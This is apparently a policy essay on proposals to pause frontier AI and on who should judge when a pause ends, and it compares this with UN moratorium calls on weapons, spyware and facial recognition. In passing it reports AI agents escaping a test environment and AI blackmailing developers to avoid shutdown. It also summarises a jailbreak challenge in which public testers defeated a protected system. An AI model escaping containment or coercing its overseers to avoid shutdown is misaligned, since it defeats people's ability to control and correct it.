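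Casar replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop under certain conditions, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. It also asserts that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused in August, though on terms it chose itself.

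Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

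In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. The restriction would apply "until we have better control on the situation", he told the podcast *Machine Gods*. That condition for lifting the restriction is vaguer than anything in either bill. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

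### A draft agreement between countries

An international limit would answer the objection about pausing alone, but several governments would then have to agree on when to lift it. Aaron Scher and co-authors published a draft of such an agreement in 2025. According to the summary in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track the production of new chips, restrict research that could make the limit useless, and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

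Finke quotes three of the draft's conditions for ending the agreement: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". These conditions cover more of the problem than the American bills do, because they require evidence about the technology, protection against misuse, and an end to the race that makes companies hurry.

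Each also depends on a judgment, because scientists can dispute what counts as a consensus and governments can dispute what counts as caution. Finke adds that the joint project could become more powerful than any single member state, so governments might be slow to create it. If the agreement could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep everyone else under the limit by staying out.

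The most intrusive part of the draft restricts research, because better methods weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves between threefold (close to Carlsmith's figure) and sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, after five years developers could stay within an unchanged limit and train a model that would have needed 3⁵ = 243 times as much computation at the start. If the body overseeing the pause could only raise the limit, the pause would gradually end without any decision to lift it.

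Restricting research could slow this erosion. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which might be feasible because few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. He concedes that this approach would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

### Finke's criteria for ending a limit

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote his paper because most proposals for limiting AI describe the restrictions at length but only briefly cover how they end. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used for training, and that none of them can switch off another's data centres. They would keep to the agreement mainly out of fear for their reputations.

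He looked for precedents in treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences, which allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had endangered a party's supreme interests. North Korea invoked a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still do not accept that it has left.

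Finke proposes four criteria for judging a release condition, which he ranks in this order:

1. **Accuracy.** The condition should hold only when the risks really have fallen enough, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it.
2. **Sovereignty.** Governments should keep enough freedom to act on their own judgment, or they may refuse to sign, or may cheat.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met, using evidence they all trust.
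4. **Precedent.** Governments will have more confidence in a type of condition that has worked in earlier treaties.

He then rates seven types of condition.

| Condition | How the limit would loosen or end | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | All parties consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time | A date arrives, unless the parties extend | Low | Medium | High | High |
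| Extraordinary events | One country withdraws | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Existing systems cause no serious harm for a period | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global project | Countries set up a joint developer | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness | Safety research and society's defences have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | The parties agree on the real condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

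The ratings are Finke's own judgments, and some are debatable. He gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy, but he also warns that a period without incidents under the limit may be weak evidence about stronger models trained after the limit ends. Someone who wanted to prolong the limit could also cause an incident deliberately.

Progress in preparedness is the only type that scores high on accuracy, his most important criterion. But he recommends no particular measure of it, because nobody knows how to specify one well enough, so his recommendation combines several types. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose release conditions. The conditions must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not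 agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts to the chemicals destroying it. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions would apply from the start, and the parties would postpone the decision about lifting them.

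The four-month notice period is based on the worry that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to respond when the site opened. A member that discovered the construction two months late would still be under the limit for two months after the opening. Finke found the notice period short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had studied. He would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could catch up.

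The default is the weakest part of the plan. If the parties reject the organisation's proposals and then fail to agree on an extension, the limit ends, so the government most eager to resume could end it by refusing both. Finke wants the parties' consent because some would find the organisation's conditions too strict and others too lax, and because governments are more likely to sign an agreement they can leave. But that freedom would also make developers expect the limit to end, and he notes that companies confident of an expiry would spend the last years preparing to restart.

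### Six possible judges

The bills and draft agreements rely on different people to decide when a pause should end. The table compares these people with two other groups, the developers and the voting public.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Capture or deadlock | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Limited, mostly borrowed from witnesses and lobbyists | Members need donors and votes | High, since voters can remove them | Both: organised users can win it over, and divided parties can block it | Virginia's legislature let police use facial recognition again after a year |
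| Regulator | Potentially high, if it can hire experts and inspect | Depends on who appoints its head | Moderate, borrowed from the law that created it | Capture by the firms it supervises | New York's education commissioner barred facial recognition after a public study |
| Expert council | High on the science, no special knowledge of acceptable risk | Weak if members build or sell the technology | Low, unless governments appoint it | Capture through the choice of members | Biologists at Asilomar cleared most of their own experiments to resume |
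| The parties jointly | Uneven, because each keeps secrets | Each pursues its own interests | High between governments | Deadlock | The whaling commission accepted its scientists' formula but never used it |
| Developer | Highest | None | Low | Already captured, seldom deadlocked | OpenAI ended its September pause after eleven days |
| Public vote | Low | High, apart from paid campaigning | Highest at home, none abroad | Capture through advertising and the wording of the question | The data-centre bill wants communities to approve each site |

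Developers have the best information about whether to lift a pause and the largest stake in the decision. On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote that pausing was infeasible and undesirable and that he believed AI could be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage and disagrees. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. This condition for resuming is diplomatic, so it could be met while the technology was no less dangerous.

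A developer can also change who assesses its models. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026, days after OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability, that the company had dismantled the team responsible for assessing how dangerous its models are. OpenAI rated Astra critical a few weeks later, so someone was still doing assessments. But a regulator needs staff whom the company can't reassign.

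An obvious remedy is to split the work, as New York did for its schools. Finke would have an expert body propose conditions for governments to accept. The experts would assess the evidence, and politicians would decide how much risk is tolerable. A public vote is better suited to deciding on tolerable risk than to assessing evidence, though voters in one country cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

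Requiring more judges to agree makes approval less likely for safe models as well as dangerous ones. In a hypothetical case, a single judge approves 80% of safe models and mistakenly approves 20% of dangerous ones. If three such judges must all agree, they approve 0.8³, or about 51%, of the safe models and 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the dangerous ones. Where a mistake could be irreversible, it may be worth rejecting about half of the safe models to stop nearly all of the dangerous ones. This calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Three panels that all relied on the developer's own test results would tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring all three to agree would add delay without much protection. A legislature, a regulator and an expert council are useful checks on one another only if at least one of them can run its own tests.

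### Precise conditions and broad ones

The judge also needs to know what to look for, and developers may meet the wording of a precise condition without meeting its purpose. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. If a treaty had required that no tester succeed on all ten test cases, the system would have passed in the private trial and failed in the public one, so a developer allowed to choose the testers and the number of hours could determine the result.

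The number can also measure the wrong thing, as Virginia's accuracy requirement for police software does by ignoring false matches.

Broad conditions are harder to cheat but also harder to satisfy. Finke considers, for instance, having an expert council estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within 25 years. Governments could reject the estimate because they worried more about unemployment or were willing to take more risk than the council. More precise wording would not necessarily produce agreement, since even the whaling commission's exact formula failed to produce it.

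Moving in small steps makes both problems less severe. Finke envisages raising the limit gradually, so passing a flawed test would only let developers train a slightly larger model. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations by doublings would take seven steps, each with its own check. Outsiders could choose new tests for each step and keep them secret until the day of the test. The limit would need to rise more slowly than the doublings alone suggest, because if efficiency triples every year, better methods add the equivalent of an extra doubling every seven or eight months.

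Small steps help only if danger grows gradually. Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If one doubling produced such a model, lowering the limit afterwards would prevent later models like it, but the model would still exist. The judge would have to set the size of each step without knowing which one would produce a model that dangerous.

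Finke would set the condition later, when governments will know more, including how the limit has affected safety research. But by then they will also know which countries' companies are likely to pass. A government that signs before it knows this has more reason to accept an even-handed test than one that can see its own developers would fail. The parties could keep some of the advantages of deciding early and of deciding late by agreeing at the outset how they will vote on the condition and whether the limit stays in place if a vote fails, and leaving only the test for later.

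## Why international calls for a moratorium rarely become binding, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, UN officials and experts have asked governments for moratoria on autonomous weapons, spyware, facial recognition and other high-risk AI. None of these calls has produced a legally binding international halt, so governments have never had to agree on how to end one. Governments usually responded with talks, resolutions or voluntary codes that included some of the proposed safeguards but not the halt.

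### Lethal autonomous robots

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on lethal autonomous robots, weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework for them.

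Heyns's condition for lifting the moratorium was clearer than most later ones, since everyone would know whether governments had agreed on a framework, and no government could declare the condition met by itself. But a country that stopped would have had to wait for its rivals to agree, and any rival could prolong the wait by refusing.

Britain told the Human Rights Council that it opposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons because existing law was enough. The United States had issued a licensing rule in 2012, a directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. No major military power declared a moratorium.

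Within six months of Heyns's presentation, governments had agreed to discuss the weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A formal group of experts began work in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles. In 2021 they failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a resolution for further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three. But the Assembly could not order the Geneva group to write a treaty.

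By September 2026 Ukraine had reportedly tested weapons of this kind, and Volker Türk, the UN human-rights chief, was calling for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva finally agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

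Governments never adopted the moratorium Heyns proposed, but they have begun to write the framework that would have ended it. From 2013 to 2026, countries that wanted autonomous weapons could develop them while the talks continued.

### Facial recognition and high-risk AI

The Human Rights Council responded to Michelle Bachelet's September 2021 call for moratoria with a resolution on digital privacy, adopted without a vote on 7 October. The resolution asked states to ensure that facial recognition does not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, but it did not ask them to stop using the technology. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already prohibited such surveillance, so this part of the resolution added little for most states.

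The General Assembly came closer to Bachelet's wording in resolution 78/265, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States drafted the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In it, the Assembly asks states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

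| Text | What should stop | Release condition | Judge of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelet's report, September 2021 | Sale and use of high-risk AI, and use of remote biometric recognition in public | Adequate safeguards, with a longer list for biometrics | Not named |
| Human Rights Council, October 2021 | Unlawful surveillance, but not the technology | None | Not applicable |
| General Assembly, March 2024 | Use of AI that cannot comply with human-rights law or poses undue risks | None | Not named |

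The General Assembly's resolution, which covers only non-military AI, kept Bachelet's ban on AI that nobody can operate lawfully, almost in her own words, but changed her moratorium considerably. It left out sales, which suits countries that export the technology. It also left out the words "unless and until adequate safeguards" exist, so a government doesn't have to put any safeguards in place before it resumes use. And it replaced "high" risks with "undue" ones. An undue risk is one that the benefits do not justify, so a government that considers its cameras worthwhile can keep using them even if it accepts that the risks are high.

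Countries that make or use the technology could accept this wording because it did not require them to change anything. Campaigners can still quote it against a government whose AI clearly breaks human-rights law, and many of the governments they are likely to challenge co-sponsored it.

### A treaty clause that mentions moratoria

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closer to a binding rule. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or other appropriate measures, for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that assesses a use and decides to allow it has complied. Each party also chooses which uses to assess, because the duty covers only those it considers incompatible.

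The clause has some practical value. Parties must report to one another on how they carry out the convention, so a government that allowed a controversial use might have to explain its reasoning. A legislator who wanted a moratorium could also ask whether the government had done the assessment. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

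The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. No signatory ratified it in the first year.

### Spyware

In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that governments had used NSO Group's Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and politicians. The next month several UN experts asked all states to stop the sale and transfer of surveillance technology until they had regulations guaranteeing that its use complied with human-rights standards. David Kaye had asked for much the same thing two years earlier.

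Costa Rica became the first state to endorse a moratorium on spyware in April 2022. It has no army and no significant spyware industry, so it gave up little. The European Parliament considered a moratorium after its own inquiry, but in June 2023 it instead recommended that member states be allowed to go on using spyware only if they met certain conditions, including properly investigating past abuses and bringing their laws into line with European court rulings. Parliament wanted the European Commission to assess whether they had met the conditions, but the recommendation was not binding.

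The United States did more than any other government to limit the spyware trade. In November 2021 it restricted American exports to NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, and in March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or carried a significant risk of misuse. These measures covered only particular companies and uses, and they depended on which administration was in office. In August 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a suspended contract with Paragon, a spyware maker founded in Israel.

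Britain and France took a different approach in 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners. More than twenty governments endorsed its code of practice in April 2025. The code is voluntary and allows for lawful government use of hacking tools. Its recommendations are that governments regulate their own use, subject it to independent oversight and consider human rights in export decisions. Israel did not endorse the code. The governments that did include Greece and Hungary, despite earlier scandals in both countries over spyware used against journalists.

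The code includes several safeguards that the UN experts had wanted in place before sales resumed. But sales never stopped, so a government loses nothing by being slow to adopt the safeguards.

### Red lines for frontier AI

At a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced a new appeal to restrain frontier AI (Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no one may cross, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has also signed.

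The organisers define a red line as something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, which makes it a ban. They offer examples, such as giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This helped attract signatures from people who would have disagreed about the details. It also left governments fifteen months to agree on which red lines to set and how to define them, and by early December 2026 they had not done so.

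The UN has set up places to discuss the subject. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces the UN's work from an advisory body in 2023 to a scientific panel, which warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business wanted the new dialogue to bring countries closer to agreement on when developers should have to pause deployment. But the panel can only advise, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion.

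UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for red lines on AI in 2026, in remarks published by the United Nations. He also proposed a pledge that no company would deploy AI accessible to children without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. The pledge would make release conditional on these safeguards, but only for companies that choose to accept it.

### Did Türk ask for a pause?

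On 7 September 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" and asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety, according to Raja (2026), in *UN*. He called for independent verification and for red lines agreed by the countries that host AI or take part in its supply chains. He also described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful".

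OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment that July, so they already fit the UN rights chief's description. But he did not ask for a halt to training or using such systems. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and intended to deal with companies directly as well as through governments.

A week later Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)). He wanted the countries that host frontier developers to verify what the developers' systems can do, and to make the developers report serious incidents and carry out human-rights due diligence. He also asked the United States and China to align their rules so that neither would attract companies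 by being lax. The demands that Global Issues lists do not include a pause, and Dario Amodei's essay, which Türk welcomed, did not ask for a halt either.

Türk therefore asked for less than Bachelet had in 2021, even though he described a greater danger. In February he had compared AI with medicines, which companies must test before they sell them, but he asked AI companies for a human-rights impact assessment (UN News (2026)). A drug regulator can keep a product off the market, while a company that assesses itself decides what to do about the result. His office's June 2026 report on digital technology also centres on due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

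He may have judged that governments were more likely to accept reporting and verification than a halt. There is a case for starting with reporting and verification, because a government needs to know what its developers' models can do before it can decide sensibly when to stop development or let it resume.

### The civil-society appeal

More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts did ask for a halt, as the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records. Their joint statement of 29 September 2026 appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories want an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, which they define as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to people. It would last until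 five conditions are met:

- **Certification.** Independent assessors check models against internationally agreed safety and human-rights standards before release, including whether people can contain them and shut them down.
- **Transparency.** Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
- **Due diligence.** Companies must prevent harm to people and the environment throughout the supply chain, and executives can face criminal liability.
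- **Prohibited capabilities.** Governments ban systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outruns efforts to contain it.
- **Critical sectors.** Governments impose strict controls on AI in areas such as health and finance.

These terms combine the legal and procedural safeguards that human-rights campaigners wanted for facial recognition with the technical demonstrations that AI safety campaigners want for training. The halt would continue by default, but the signatories did not say who would decide whether all five conditions had been met. Certification would also depend on international standards, so a country could prolong the moratorium by refusing to agree to any.

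The signatories ask companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models, but they ask governments to halt only "development, financing and sale". A government could therefore comply fully and leave existing models running. The signatories also want investors to withhold money from frontier AI until companies stop, which could put pressure on developers even if no government acts.

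This appeal competed with many others for governments' attention. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, 2026). In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four other letters, including the one by employees of AI companies, and found that few people had signed more than one. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the letters. All four groups wanted independent oversight, but they had worked separately and had different priorities. A government can respond to so many requests by choosing the mildest.

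### The United States and China

World leaders discussed AI at the General Assembly in the third week of September. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies such a scheme would restrain, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

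Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

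Neither government has agreed to stop any AI training. The incident channel could still help make a joint halt possible, because each side would need a way to learn about the other's accidents before it could trust one.

### Testing the explanations

People who follow these negotiations offer several reasons why moratoria don't become binding. One way to test these reasons is to check whether the same obstacles existed when a moratorium worked, as the UN's call to end large-scale driftnet fishing did after 1989.

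| Obstacle | Autonomous weapons | Facial recognition | Spyware | Frontier AI | Driftnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caller could not make law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Important states used or hosted the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States claimed security exemptions | The subject is military | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Each state could judge its own compliance | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
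| Outsiders could not easily verify a halt | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| A state that stopped alone lost out to rivals | Yes | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody could make refusal costly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, so far | No |

The lack of lawmaking power explains why a call has no legal force when it is made, but not whether it later becomes binding, because the General Assembly had no power to make law about driftnets either. The Security Council can bind every UN member, and in 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could impose a halt on frontier AI only if both governments already wanted one or chose not to object.

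The interests of the states that use a technology or host its makers explain more. Russia and the United States develop advanced weapons and have resisted binding rules on them. Israel licenses spyware exports and stayed out of the Pall Mall code. Costa Rica could easily endorse a moratorium because it had little to lose. These interests matter most where governments decide by consensus, as in the Geneva weapons talks, because a single objector can block an agreement. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan withdrew their driftnet fleets even though they had an interest in protecting them.

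Security exemptions affect what an agreement covers more than whether governments reach one. The Council of Europe could probably not have attracted the United States and Israel without excluding defence, and the General Assembly's consensus also covered only non-military AI. The exemptions bring in more signatories but remove some of the uses that worried campaigners most. They would be hard to avoid with frontier AI, because armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the same models as everyone else. An exemption for military training runs would allow training to continue on the largest computing clusters if a government called them military.

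Vague conditions let a government say that it already complies. Pegasus exports needed approval from Israel's defence ministry, so Israel could claim that it already had regulations when the UN experts asked for them. Governments also ignored Heyns's call for a moratorium, even though its condition was not vague. Better drafting would make an adopted moratorium harder to evade, but it would not give governments another reason to adopt one.

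Verification is a serious problem for autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Driftnet boats were easier to check because aircraft could spot them. Large training runs are closer to driftnets, since they need big data centres, but governments have made no more progress on them than on weapons. Governments will also make promises that nobody can verify if they have little wish to break them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that the United States and China have already agreed not to let AI control nuclear launches, although neither can inspect the other's command system.

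Competition is a good explanation for why calls for a moratorium on weapons or frontier AI rarely become binding, but a poor one for facial recognition. A country that stops scanning faces at home does not fall behind one that continues, except perhaps in selling the software. Governments refused the moratorium Bachelet called for mainly because their own police wanted the technology. Competition also did not prevent the moratorium on driftnets. A fleet that withdrew alone would have left the squid and tuna to its rivals, so all the fleets had good reason to withdraw at about the same time.

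### Making refusal costly

When the United States threatened to restrict trade, the driftnet countries had to weigh a small fishing industry against access to a huge market. The United States also wanted the nets gone, because American fishers and conservationists cared about what the nets caught.

High-seas driftnetting was easier to end because the industry was small, but someone still had to apply pressure, and small size doesn't guarantee that any amount will be enough. Commercial whaling was small too, and Norway and Japan have kept it going through decades of international disapproval.

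Spyware is a partial comparison. American export restrictions damaged NSO Group's business, which the UN experts could not do. The restrictions worked because NSO depended on American suppliers and investors, while the United States had little stake in the company's survival. That pressure became less reliable once American agencies wanted to buy spyware themselves.

For frontier AI, the United States has the most leverage over other countries because its companies design most of the advanced chips. But it also hosts the leading developers, and its president has rejected international control. No outside country has the leverage over AI developers that the United States had over the driftnet fishing nations in 1991. Aguirre wants every country to bar AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market, much like the American threat against those nations. The European Union's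 market might be large enough to try this, but the EU would lose access to some of the most capable models, whereas Americans could easily replace driftnet fish with other food. American AI companies could probably also earn enough elsewhere to continue.

This favours a coalition over a single country, especially a coalition that includes makers of chips or chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have essential parts of that supply chain, which may be why Türk addressed the supply-chain countries as well as the hosts. These governments depend on the United States for defence, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against American companies unless Washington agrees.

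### Does soft law matter anyway?

Defenders of UN calls have a good reply, which is that they measure success by what legislators later borrow and never expected a special rapporteur to bind anyone. The driftnet case supports them, because the American statute of 1992 referred to the General Assembly's moratorium and used it as the standard for punishing other countries. The UN resolutions let the United States say that it was enforcing something the world had agreed, when it would otherwise have seemed to be imposing its own fishing policy on Asia.

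AI law offers smaller examples. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both define an AI system in terms that closely follow the OECD's non-binding principles. The General Assembly repeated Bachelet's language about AI that cannot comply with human-rights law. Heyns put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda years before most people had heard of them, and the governments now drafting rules in Geneva are continuing a discussion he helped start.

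There is weaker evidence that international calls led to the moratoria themselves. Vermont, New York and Virginia had adopted their moratoria on facial recognition before Bachelet published her report in September 2021. Italy adopted its moratorium three months after the report, but legislators had proposed it in April. Local events, such as the cameras in Lockport's schools and the secret use of Clearview in Norfolk, explain the American laws better than statements from Geneva do. Legislators have taken definitions and safeguards from soft law much more often than moratoria.

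Near-universal agreement does not guarantee compliance either. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China, endorsed a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. A government that faces no penalty for ignoring a recommendation can endorse it without changing its plans.

Soft law also works slowly, and delay weakens a moratorium more than it weakens most rules. A privacy safeguard that arrives ten years late can still protect people from then on, but a halt on building something is of little use once several countries have built it. Governments took thirteen years to get from Heyns's report to a decision to start drafting, and at that pace the September 2026 appeal on frontier AI would not lead to drafting until 2039.
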